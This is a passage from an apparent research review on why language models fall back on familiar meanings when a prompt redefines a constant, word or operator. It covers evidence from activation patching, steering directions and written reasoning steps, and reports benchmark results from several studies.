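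A ball's diameter is a supplied measurement, not a redefined name, so these slopes don't directly measure how strongly a model holds to a new value of pi. They do help separate two meanings of weighing. A model that averaged the logarithms of the two values of pi, with a weight of 0.7 on the new one, would use about 3.85 for pi and answer 15.4 to "What is pi times 4?" In the Bayesian example, the model answers either 16.8 or 12.57, and the evidence changes how likely each answer is. Stringli and colleagues would have classed 15.4 as completely wrong, along with refusals, so their counts don't show how often models give such in-between answers.

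### A direction for reliance on context

If models weigh the prompt against what they learned in training, their activations might represent the balance between the two. Minder, Du and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts containing a false statement (such as "the capital of France is London"), an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question about the capital. They then patched activations at the last token between runs that differed only in the instruction. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, while the answers themselves depended on later layers, especially layer 24. The model apparently selected its source before it retrieved the answer.

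In layer 16 they found a single direction, a vector u of length 1, that carried this choice. They could set it by hand by replacing the part of the activation that lies along u:

h(new) = h − (u · h)u + cu

The model should answer from the prompt when c = 6 and from memory when c = −6. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction and used only c to select the source. The model then gave both answers correctly for 83% of the items, compared with 95% when it could read the instruction. Using the same direction in the original model gave 73%, so the further training had not created the direction.

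One of their datasets comes close to redefining a constant. The prompt states that 5 = 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, so the answer is 3 if the model uses its stored knowledge and 5 if it follows the prompt. In general, the models followed the prompt better when it stated the final answer than when it changed only part of the calculation. Making a model favour the prompt may therefore help it answer "What is pi?" without making 4.2 available for multiplication in the circle question.

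Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found similar directions in four models by a simpler method. They took the difference between the average activations for questions on their own and for the same questions after a contradicting passage. Varying how much of this difference they added to the activations shifted the answers gradually. In Gemma-2-9B, steering towards memory raised the share of stored answers on one test from 32.8% to 80.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, without any steering, an eightfold increase in contextual evidence raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 49.4% to 73.5%. The odds of those answers against stored ones rose from about 1.5 to 4.3, far less than they would have if every addition were independent evidence of equal strength.

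The direction may partly reflect the presence of a passage in the prompt. Lou and colleagues also built vectors from passages that agreed with the stored answer or were unrelated to it. These vectors pointed in nearly the same direction but had weaker effects. They call their direction a useful control axis, not a complete mechanism.

A single number also can't show how strong each side is. If the prompt supports one answer with a strength of 5 and memory supports another with a strength of 5, the difference is zero, just as it is if both strengths are 1. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein found in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) that one direction fails to separate the two contributions when the sources agree or complement each other, and that two directions do much better. For a redefined constant, a second direction could help distinguish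 a strong default from a weak definition, which can't be done from the balance alone.

### Whether weighing is a mechanism

One can object that weighing only describes the results. The log-odds of any two answers can always be split afterwards into a prior and some evidence. Their sum also has the same form as the competition between recall and the definition in the view that the stored value is too strong, with the prior in place of recall. Attention heads that push towards different answers could produce this sum without representing how likely a writer is to abandon a definition. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model would carry out the inference.

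Models also break rules that exact Bayesian reasoning must obey. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one such rule on data whose order carries no information, like a series of coin tosses. A model that continues the series itself learns nothing new about the coin, so its predictions should stay the same on average. In models including Llama 2 and GPT-4, predictions drifted over longer continuations. This is evidence against exact Bayesian inference in general, but weaker evidence against the view that models weigh definitions as evidence, because the order of sentences in a text does carry information.

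Order raises a different problem for the weighing view. In the redefinition study, a later sentence often overrode the instruction. But when Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, put two conflicting instructions in one message, the 14 models tested followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases. A defender can say that a second instruction is a different kind of evidence from an example of usage. Without an independent measure of how much each kind counts, however, the view could accommodate either result.

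The best reply to the objection is a prediction that doesn't follow from the rival views. Suppose the prompt "Let pi = 4.2" is followed by either "This worksheet contains many misprints" or "This worksheet contains many diagrams", and then by a request for pi times 4. Neither added sentence mentions pi or a number, and both put the same distance between the definition and the question. If the model weighs the definition as evidence, the misprints sentence should lower the margin more than the diagrams sentence does. The effect should also be larger for pi than for x, since x has no usual value to return to. Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment can't settle this, because every sentence they inserted contained one of the two candidate words.

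Researchers could then look for the cause in the activations. Weighing would have a plausible mechanism if the remark about misprints moved the activations along the context-reliance direction towards memory, and moving them back restored 16.8. Some evidence suggests that models represent both options while they read. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained on activations, on prompts in which three examples follow one arithmetic rule and a fourth follows another. The probes detected both rules at once. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) found that when false context changed the answers of three models, it mostly added a vector almost at right angles to the direction of the correct answer instead of subtracting that answer.

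Predicting a model's choice from its activations does not show what causes the choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that probes predicted which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow with 93% to 97% accuracy, yet equally accurate probes found different directions in the activations. The context-reliance direction has better support because changing it changes the answer, but none of these studies tested whether an ordinary sentence after a definition affects the answer through that direction.

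### When the default is a reasonable answer

Sometimes a good reader should return to the default. A worksheet might set pi = 4.2 for its first exercise and later ask how much paint a real circular table needs. The definition probably no longer applies there, and a painter who used 4.2 would buy about a third too much. A prompt may also leave unclear whether it is giving a symbol a new meaning or supposing that the quantity itself has changed. In such cases, a reader has to weigh the definition against what follows to understand it, and a model that applied every definition without limit would make different mistakes.

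Goworek and Dubossarsky's tests of other wordings suggest that their model's answers depend partly on the scope of the redefinition. When the redefinition applied for the rest of the conversation, a reinforcing sentence made "letter" 15 points more likely. When it applied to "the next sentence only", the inserted sentence was the only one it covered, and "letter" became 14 points less likely. Moving away from the redefinition was correct in that case, but a test that counted every ordinary answer as a reversion would score it as an error.

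A model that returns to the default without telling the user is harder to defend. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConInstruct*, found that most of the commercial models they tested were good at detecting conflicting instructions when asked to look for them. In ordinary tasks, the models rarely mentioned the conflict or asked what the user wanted. Laddha and colleagues searched replies for phrases typical of flagging a conflict or hedging, and found them in at most 2.92%. If a model answered "12.57, using the ordinary value of pi", the user could correct it at once, but the number alone doesn't show that the model set the definition aside.

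## The view that wording and missing steps cause the failure

A model might be able to work with pi = 4.2 and still answer 12.57 because of how the question was asked. On this view, two features of the usual test cause reversion. Ordinary prose about circles resembles the training text in which pi was 3.14159, so it leads the model to use the old value. And a model that has to answer immediately cannot write out the substitution first. If so, users could prevent reversion by rewording the prompt or asking the model to show its working.

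### Written steps on Redefine Math

The early evidence for this view is strong. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Tay and Le (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on Redefine Math with and without *chain-of-thought prompting*, which gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The eight sub-tasks of Redefine Math redefine symbols and constants, for example by giving pi and e new values or telling the model to treat "+" as a digit. Both kinds of prompt listed the answer options and included at least one solved example. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the sub-tasks.

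| Sub-task | 62 billion parameters, no steps | With steps | 540 billion parameters, no steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine pi | 62 | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| Redefine e | 53 | 100 | 59 | 100 |
| Treat "+" as a digit | 43 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Treat a number as text | 65 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Redefine pi, with modulo | 56 | 43 | 45 | 47 |

With written steps, both models reached 100% on seven of the eight sub-tasks. The eighth also requires finding the remainder when dividing multi-digit numbers, such as 876 mod 23, so the models may have failed at the division rather than at using the new value of pi. Written steps helped the 8-billion-parameter model less consistently. It reached 100% on treating "+" as a digit but only 55% on redefining pi, up from 40%.

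The prompt format alone had large effects. With the original prompts, which had no solved example, the largest model scored 8% on redefining e. The new format raised this to 59% without the model writing any steps, but lowered the score on treating a number as text from 43% to 10%. The solved examples with steps probably also showed the model how to apply a redefinition, so some of the gain may come from imitating them.

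### What a written step changes

Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs all its layers again to produce the next one. For the circle question, a model could write:

> The area is pi × 2². Here pi = 4.2, so the area is 4.2 × 4 = 16.8.

The formula puts the missing name into the text, so lexical lookup can now match "pi" with the definition. To continue "pi =", the model only has to copy what followed the same words earlier. At "4.2 × 4 =", it no longer has to look up pi and only has to multiply two numbers that appear a few tokens earlier. A model that can multiply is therefore unlikely to write 12.57.

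The two values still compete, but now at the step where the model writes the value of pi. If it writes "pi = 3.14" there, the same copying carries the default into the answer, and the rest of the calculation will look sound.

Extra steps can hurt if they give the model more chances to write the default value, and a long piece of reasoning has many such chances. Suppose pi has been redefined as 4.2 and, to use an invented figure, the model has a 2% chance of writing the default each time it needs pi. If it needs the value thirty times and each time is independent, the chance of at least one reversion is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Real mentions aren't independent, because each 4.2 the model writes is another one to copy, and the model may also correct a slip.

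### Reasoning models that return to the familiar problem

Reasoning models are further trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles, each a familiar problem with a changed condition. One puzzle changes the rabbit problem that leads to the Fibonacci numbers by making the starting pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual sequence. Another prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

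Jang and colleagues wanted to separate these failures from simple misreading. They had another language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the changed condition, and then scored only the responses that passed:

score = correct responses that registered the condition / all responses that registered the condition

The next table gives these scores in percent, with long reasoning off and on. The mathematics column covers the 34 problems adapted from AIME, a US school competition.

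| Model | Mathematics, off | Mathematics, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46 | 24 | 74 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 33 | 74 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 57 | 80 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 50 | 70 | 69 |

The Qwen models lost much of their accuracy when they reasoned at length, although they had registered the new condition. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed on the puzzles, and neither did Claude's on the mathematics, so longer reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. The models were told to reason step by step in both modes, which means these results compare shorter working with longer working. They don't contradict Wei and colleagues, who compared some working with none.

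To see when models returned to the familiar solution, Jang and colleagues used a numerical measure of text similarity to find the share of reasoning paragraphs that were closer to a solution of the original problem than to one of the changed problem. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In failed responses from the reasoning models, the share also rose as the reasoning went on. This fits the idea that once a model has written the default, it can copy it in later steps.

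Simple remedies had limited success. Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos, or giving it similar hints, raised its score on the changed AIME problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%. Cutting off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised that score to 54% but lowered its score on the original problems from 75% to 31%.

These problems change a condition rather than the value of a name, and the default is a whole solution method. A new value for pi should be easier to keep using, since the model can copy it. Some of the failures also fit the weighing view at least as well as this one. A model that treats a condition as a typo in effect gives it little weight as evidence of what the writer meant.

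*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to redefinition because it tested words that had been given new meanings. Its prompts replaced the digits and operators in addition problems with other symbols and supplied a key. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so a question about the capital of France encoded 34825 + 6071. GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right when the symbols were nonsense strings and 90% when they were random words, but only 40% when the words formed a question with a one-word answer. Familiar words did little harm until their arrangement suggested a different task, which supports the part of this view that concerns wording.

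The reasoning models in the study gave mixed results. The accuracy of DeepSeek's r1 fell from 96% with nonsense strings to 40% with one-word questions, while that of OpenAI's o1 fell only from 100% to 94%. DeepSeek's v3, which also writes steps but isn't a reasoning model, fell from 100% to 88%. Only o1 and r1 answered the encoded question, in 6% and 10% of cases. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that repeating the words in the reasoning may strengthen their old associations. That is possible, but the study used only five sums per condition, each repeated ten times, and o1, a reasoning model, was the most accurate of the four models.

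More recent models still make such mistakes in short problems. On seven items that redefined an operator or a gate, Thota and colleagues scored Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro at 86% (one failure each) and Gemini 3 Pro at 71% (two failures). When ChatGPT and Gemini ignored the new meaning of AB, their steps were consistent with each other but not with the definition.

### Rules in prose and in code

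If prose calls up old associations, a more formal notation might avoid them. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, tested this with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players can change the rules by moving the word blocks that state them. When the blocks read "Wall is You", for instance, the player controls the wall, which is normally an obstacle.

Xu and colleagues asked models for the next move in 45 situations. One version of the prompt described the rules in prose, and the other expressed them as code, with an explicit function that mapped WALL to YOU. They measured the difference between two probabilities:

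ΔP = P(word that follows from the rule) − P(word that fits the usual meaning)

A negative ΔP means the model favored the usual meaning. Switching from prose to code reversed this for Llama-3-70B, changing ΔP from −0.18 to +0.29.

ΔP resembles the margin but doesn't use logarithms, so it doesn't show how many times as likely one answer was as the other. A ΔP of −0.18 could come from probabilities of 0.30 and 0.48, which make the default 1.6 times as likely as the other answer, or from 0.01 and 0.19, which make it 19 times as likely.

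Xu and colleagues conclude that code strips words of their associations, but the word WALL still appears in the code, so there may be another explanation. The function states the rule's effect more explicitly. Training data also includes many programs in which a name means whatever it was last assigned, whereas walls in ordinary prose nearly always block the way. Code may therefore lead the model to treat names as reassignable without weakening their usual associations.

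Code helped less in whole games. When models wrote a program to play each level, Llama-3-70B solved 53% of levels whose rules fit common sense and 27% of those whose rules conflicted with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 69% to 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 31%. Human players dropped from 96% to 82%, so the greater difficulty of the conflicting levels probably explains only part of the models' decline. Asking for written reasoning without code left Llama-3-70B at 7% on the conflicting levels, although it raised Qwen2.5-72B from 7% to 20%.

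Further training worked better. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to turn the current rules into a program, which a search algorithm then used to choose moves. The system solved 60% of the conflicting levels after ordinary training and 76% after training on pairs of examples that showed the same board under contradictory rules. The pairs made the board useless for predicting the right program, so the model had to use the rules. Both versions wrote code, so if the notation had been the whole problem, this change in training should have made little difference.

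### Swapped and unfamiliar symbols

The strongest challenge to the idea that better notation would fix the failure comes from tests on programs with redefined operators. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models short programs in a simplified version of C and formal rules defining every operation. The models had to predict the final value of every variable.

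One change to the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators: "+" meant subtraction and "−" addition, "*" and "/" changed places, and so did "<" and ">". The other replaced the operators and keywords with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script. Both changes require the model to look up new meanings, but only the swapped operators, like a redefined pi, have an old meaning that competes with the new one. The table gives percent accuracy on human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines.

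| Model | Ordinary operators | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, answer only | 29 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, written steps | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

With written steps, Llama-3.3 70B lost 19 points when it had to use unfamiliar symbols and 72 when the familiar operators swapped meanings. The 53-point difference is a good estimate of the harm from the stored meanings. It may be too low, because the unfamiliar script also replaced words such as "while" and "break", which the swap left unchanged.

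Writing out steps raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 75% with ordinary operators and from 12% to 56% with unfamiliar symbols, but did not improve it with swapped operators. The model could evidently follow new rules when it wrote out the steps. With swapped operators, it presumably wrote ordinary sums and used their results in later steps, as the copying account predicts.

A score of 3% can result from only a moderate tendency to revert to the old meaning, because a single mistake can spoil the final values. Assuming independent errors, a model that handles each of ten redefined operators correctly 70% of the time gets the whole program right in only about 3% of cases (0.7¹⁰). An overall accuracy of 56% would correspond to about 94% per operator.

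Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested whether the models could read the rules. In a multiple-choice test, most models matched formal rules with plain descriptions almost perfectly, even when the rules swapped the operators. In another task, the models had to list the rules that a short program would use. When Llama-3.3 70B wrote out its steps, it scored 46% with swapped operators and 50% with unfamiliar symbols, a far smaller gap than for final values. A model can often find the rule for "+" by matching the symbol, without having to carry out the subtraction that "+" now stands for.

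Wording still mattered a great deal for some models. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formal notations, one of which divides each operation into smaller steps. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, scored 71% on swapped operators with the coarser notation, which the table uses, and 7% with the finer one. It scored 98% on ordinary operators with both. Changing how the prompt states a redefinition can therefore determine whether a model follows it, even when both versions are precise.

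Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with either notation on the short programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, its scores with the coarser notation were 69% for ordinary operators, 49% for unfamiliar symbols and 26% for swapped ones. The old meanings could still interfere when the model had to apply the new ones many times.

### When unfamiliar symbols are harder

A later study with the same language appears to find the opposite. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. On human-written programs, the median drop in accuracy was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with unfamiliar symbols.

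The difference probably comes from the task. The data was split equally among valid programs and five kinds of error: division by zero, modulo by zero, an undeclared variable, "break" outside a loop, and "continue" outside a loop. Of these, the swap directly changes only division. A model that ignored the swap could still classify the other five groups correctly and score up to 83%. The unfamiliar symbols, by contrast, hide the words "break" and "continue", which would otherwise help identify two of the errors.

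The scores of the best models fit this explanation. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% with ordinary operators, 98% with unfamiliar symbols and 77% with swapped operators, under the coarser notation. Ministral 3 14B with written steps scored 99%, 91% and 79%. Both handled new symbols well, but with swapped operators they scored slightly below the 83% that a model could get by ignoring the swap. Marinov and colleagues also found that the swap made models worse at detecting division by zero, which would be expected if they still treated "*" as multiplication.

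Written steps raised scores with swapped operators in this study. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, for instance, went from 57% to 81%. But its score stayed below 83%, so the whole gain could have come from the errors that the swap leaves unchanged. An overall score can't show whether the steps helped the model use the new meaning.

### What a written step does to the activations

This view explains why models that fail when they answer immediately often succeed when they can write "4.2 × 4" first, and why the same rule can work in one notation and fail in another. It doesn't explain why swapped operators cause more trouble than unfamiliar ones when the model has the same rules and space to write out its steps. The stored meaning must contribute to that difference.

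Success with written steps also fits the other three explanations. Writing 4.2 again may strengthen the new value against the default. It may put the value closer and let the model use it from the first layer, which would help if the value otherwise arrives too late. Or it may be further evidence that the writer intends to keep using 4.2. These studies measured answers and output probabilities, so they can't show which of these changes takes place in the activations.

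A researcher could separate some of them by writing the first few words of the model's answer. After "Let pi = 4.2. What is the area of a circle of radius 2?", the researcher could supply one of the following.

| Supplied text | What it gives the model |
|---|---|
| Neutral filler of the same length | More tokens to compute with, but no new information |
| "Area = pi × 4 =" | The formula and the missing name |
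| "Area = 4.2 × 4 =" | The new value, already substituted |

If filler were enough to change the answer from 12.57 to 16.8, the model would have needed only more computation. If it needed the formula, the likely cause would be that the name "pi" was missing from the text. If it succeeded only with "4.2 × 4", it could multiply but failed to replace pi with 4.2 even when the formula included pi.

Activation patching could then show where the model gets the number it multiplies. In the run with "4.2 × 4", the researcher could replace the activations at the written 4.2 with those from a run that has 5.1 in that position, and leave the definition unchanged. An answer that moved towards 20.4 would mean that the model was using the written step, while an answer that stayed at 16.8 would mean that it was still getting the value from the definition.

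## Whether the old value's strength or the new value's loss decides the answer

A familiar name can reduce the margin by raising the default's logit, lowering the stipulated answer's, or both. The default's logit should rise if the stored value is too strong, and the stipulated answer's should fall if the new value is lost before it reaches the output. Wang's study of redefined words, in which "doctor" means "forest", is the most direct test so far because it records both logits and intervenes on the activations that produce them.

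### Measuring interference with a bland word

Wang's control prompts give the same new meaning to a bland word, such as "class", and keep the same two candidate answers. Interference is the part of the margin that the familiar word costs:

interference = average margin with bland words − margin with the familiar word

For "doctor" in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, this is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61.

Keeping the candidates fixed matters because a model may score one of them higher whatever the prompt defines, perhaps because that word is more common. This difference is in both margins, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the effect of having "doctor" in the prompt instead of a word with weaker associations.

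The full set has 176 redefinitions, each worded in four ways: as a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a term in a technical document, and an interpretation that holds for one passage. Wang ran all 704 prompts on eleven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Mean interference ranged from 1.31 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, which means the familiar word cut the odds of the stipulated answer over the default by an average factor of 4 to 15, depending on the model. The "doctor" example is well above these averages.

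The redefinitions fall into four families. The last column of the table shows how much interference grew for each extra unit of the default's lead over the stipulated answer. Wang measured this lead without any redefinition in the prompt.

| Family | Example (word, new meaning, default answer) | Mean interference | Prompts with interference | Slope on the default's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | small, big, tiny | 1.16 | 70% | 0.026 |
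| Arbitrary meanings | doctor, forest, hospital | 3.97 | 92% | 0.202 |
| Another sense or entity | Python, programming, snake | 2.66 | 86% | 0.150 |
| Technical terms | port, socket, harbor | 2.54 | 84% | 0.185 |

### How much of the default's lead gets through

Across all four families, the slope of interference against default strength was 0.114 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.15), controlling for factors such as word frequency and the number of tokens in each answer. Stronger defaults interfere more, as expected if the stored value is too strong, but the effect is small. A default whose lead is 10 units larger has odds about 22,000 times greater, but it causes only 1.1 units more interference, a factor of three in odds.

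In the simplest additive model, each unit of the default's lead reduces the margin by one unit, so the slope should be close to 1. An imprecise measure of the lead would flatten the slope, but it would have to be very imprecise to flatten it that much.

One possible reason is that a definition also weakens the default. Zhang and Lin saw a similar effect when they gave three models "new discoveries" that contradicted stored facts. The stored answer's logit fell sharply in the late layers, often from strongly positive to around zero or below.

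The slope could also be shallow because the model averages its predictions over two readings of the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 90% weight to the reading in which "doctor" means "forest" and 10% to the ordinary one. Under the stipulated reading, "forest" has a probability of 0.2 and "hospital" 0.0001. Under the ordinary reading, "hospital" has 0.1 and "forest" 0.001. The weighted averages are about 0.18 for "forest" and 0.01 for "hospital", a log-probability margin of 2.9.

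If "forest" becomes a hundred times less likely under the ordinary reading, the default's lead doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the margin stays at 2.9, because nearly all of the probability of "forest" comes from the stipulated reading. A change in the lead would affect the margin only if it came from a change in how likely "hospital" is. A shallow slope is therefore evidence against simple addition, but it doesn't show which of the two alternatives is right.

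The slope for opposites is close to zero, and its interval includes zero. The old word may help the new meaning as well as the default, since "small" is associated with "big" almost as strongly as with "tiny". In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, interference for opposites was negative, at −0.63, so the familiar word did slightly better than the bland ones. These prompts also asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the other families asked for "a word related to" it. Wang suggests that asking for a synonym may trigger a routine for handling opposites in instruction-tuned models, but did not test this.

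### Repairing the prompt at three words

To find the source of the interference, Wang used activation patching on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. All the patched prompts redefined words as their opposites and used the game wording. Wang saved activations from a prompt such as "class means big" and copied them into the run with "small means big", at up to three positions: the defined word, its new meaning, and the word in the question. The measure of success was

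recovery = (patched margin − original margin) / (bland-word margin − original margin)

A recovery of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the patch restored the whole margin. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the patch replaced the input to layer 3. The middle column shows a prompt roughly equivalent to the patched one, if activations that early still represent little more than the words themselves.

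| Activations copied | Roughly equivalent prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Defined word | "Class" means big. What is a synonym of "small"? | −2.46 |
| New meaning | "Small" means big. What is a synonym of "small"? | 0.03 |
| Word in the question | "Small" means big. What is a synonym of "class"? | −2.35 |
| Defined word and word in the question | "Class" means big. What is a synonym of "class"? | 0.89 |
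| All three | The same | 0.99 |

The middle column explains the negative figures. Copying only one of the two names leaves a definition that doesn't apply to the question, so it no longer supports the answer "big". Copying both makes the definition match the question again. The third activation adds a little more because "big" in the original run already contains some information from the "small" before it.

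The best patches for three of the five models came after only two or three layers, so close to the input that a recovery near 1 is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems. If Wang had replaced the two names before the first layer, the patched run would have been identical to the run with the bland word, and the recovery would have been exactly 1 whatever mechanism the model used. Wang acknowledges that early patches on the two names behave like a change of input.

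The evidence from the other two models is better because their best patches were near the middle of the network. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, copying one or two positions never made the margin worse. Copying only the defined word recovered 0.07 and only the word in the question 0.30, so by that depth the activations were no longer interchangeable with the words. Copying all three positions recovered 1.05, compared with 0.69 for the two names.

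The gap between three positions and the best pair measures how far the familiar word has already affected its new meaning. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.36 across the five models. When Wang used some items to choose the patch and others to test it, the average gap was still positive in every model, but the range across splits included zero in both instruction-tuned models. One of these models, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, had only 14 usable items, while the other four models had 32 each.

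### Which answer's logit changed

Wang then kept the copied names but took the activation at the new meaning from a different redefinition, so that "big" might receive the activation of "cold". Recovery was worse for all 142 items. Average recovery in each model ranged from −0.54 to −4.26, meaning the patch left the margin further below the bland-word margin than before.

The next table splits each change in the margin into the changes in its two logits. The "right meaning" columns show the results of the successful patch, and the "other meaning" columns show the results of the patch with the wrong activation.

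| Model | Right meaning: stipulated | Default | Margin | Other meaning: stipulated | Default | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.4 | −3.1 | +1.7 | −12.8 | −5.3 | −7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −7.0 | −11.1 | +4.1 | −16.5 | −13.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.8 | −5.6 | +3.8 | −16.9 | −8.0 | −8.9 |
| OLMo-1B | −1.4 | −3.4 | +2.0 | −7.7 | −5.5 | −2.2 |

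In every model, the wrong activation lowered the default more than the right one did, but it didn't restore the margin because it lowered the stipulated answer even more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the default fell by 5.3 units and the stipulated answer by 12.8, so the margin shrank by 7.5. Weakening the default helps only if the stipulated answer falls by less.

Wang concludes that almost any patch at these positions weakens the default, and that a successful patch stands out because it preserves the stipulated answer. This describes the table correctly, but it doesn't show that interference consists of losing the new meaning. The fall in the stipulated answer is largely built into the comparison, because replacing the activation of "big" with that of "cold" effectively changes the prompt to "class means cold", and a model that follows definitions should then no longer answer "big".

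Another of Wang's controls, which copied all three activations from a different redefinition, has the same problem. The change in the margin was within 0.6 units of the change in the table. This is expected, since both patches give the model a usable definition with the wrong meaning.

The successful patch is more informative about interference because it replaces a familiar word with a bland one while keeping the meaning the same. If the interference came from lost support for the stipulated answer, "big", the patch should have raised that answer's logit. It did so only in Gemma-2-2B, by 0.2 units, and lowered it in the other four models. The margin improved because the default's logit fell further. Compared with the bland word, then, the familiar word raised the default's logit by 3 to 11 units and lowered the stipulated answer's logit only in Gemma-2-2B.

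That looks like good evidence that the stored meaning is too strong, but raw logits can't quite establish it, because only the differences between logits affect the output probabilities. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the stipulated answer's logit fell by 7 and the default's by 11. If the patch lowered all the logits by 7, then the default lost 4 relative to the other words, but if it lowered them all by 11, the stipulated answer gained 4. Log-probabilities, or changes measured against a set of unrelated words, would distinguish these cases and be easy to compute from the same runs.

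Wang also looked for the parts of the network that use the repaired activations. Disabling the most important attention heads and MLP layers one at a time reduced recovery by 0.19 to 0.62. Disabling any one of eight other components, mostly late MLP layers, raised recovery by more than 0.3. These eight may be suppressing the stipulated answer, as the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 do. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, the effects of several interventions on heads don't necessarily add up, so these figures can't be summed into a share of the interference.

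### A donor with the same meaning

A better control would copy the new meaning's activation from another prompt where the new meaning is the same word. Wang lists such a *same-target donor* as future work. If the patched run already has the activations of "class" in place of those of "small" at both names, a researcher could take the activation at "big" from several donors.

| Donor prompt | What it shares with "class means big" |
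|---|---|
| "Record means big." | The word, its role as a new meaning, and its place in the first definition |
| "Point means cold. Record means big." | The word and its role, but not its place in the first definition |
| "The house is big." | The word only |
| "Record means cold." | The role and the place, but not the word |

The last donor is like the one Wang used. If the other three restored the margin equally well, the model would need only the word "big" from that position, and the collapse with "cold" would not help explain how the model ties a meaning to a name. If "The house is big" failed while the first two worked, the activation would have to mark "big" as a new meaning. In both cases the researcher should check which logit moved, because a rise in the default's logit could also lower the margin.

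The second donor matters because of binding IDs. Under that scheme, "big" would have the same ID in the first donor as in the original, since it belongs to the first pair in both prompts. The first donor could therefore restore the whole margin even if the model depended on the ID. The second donor gives "big" a different ID but also a later position, so the researcher would have to compensate for the shift, for instance by putting filler before the original definition.

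The control should also cover a range of layers, including later ones, because David and Fomin found signs of binding only well after the earliest layers. After two or three layers, the activation of "big" probably reflects the word much more than its place in a definition, so all three donors might succeed for that reason alone.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) provides a precedent for the reverse test. Its donor prompt follows the same rule as the original but uses different tokens, so any improvement that remains after the patch must come from information that doesn't depend on the specific words. Using both kinds of donor on redefinitions would separate the word from its role more clearly than using either alone.

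### Misleading names and comments in code

Abdelsalam and colleagues applied patching to larger models and to prompts where models often use the familiar meaning. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the first, the names and comments agree with the code. In the second, a small change makes a name or comment misleading, such as "odd" instead of "even". In the third, the names and comments stay the same but the code changes, for instance to test for 1 instead of 0. The matched versions have the same number of tokens, so activations from one can replace those at the same positions in another.

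The models had to predict what the function would output. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Model | Words and code agree | Misleading words | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 89 | 44 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 64 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 73 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78 | 36 | 33 |

The average drop was 39.7 points. Up to 49% of the answers to conflicting prompts matched the misleading words, so many of the errors were not random. When the models wrote unit tests for the same functions, the share of correct test cases also fell, by 18.5 to 43.9 points. Some passing tests hid the conflict because they used inputs for which both interpretations give the same result.

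These drops don't show how often misleading comments cause errors in ordinary code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one model got the consistent version right and followed the misleading words in the inconsistent version. They needed such pairs for patching, but choosing them this way makes the average effect larger.

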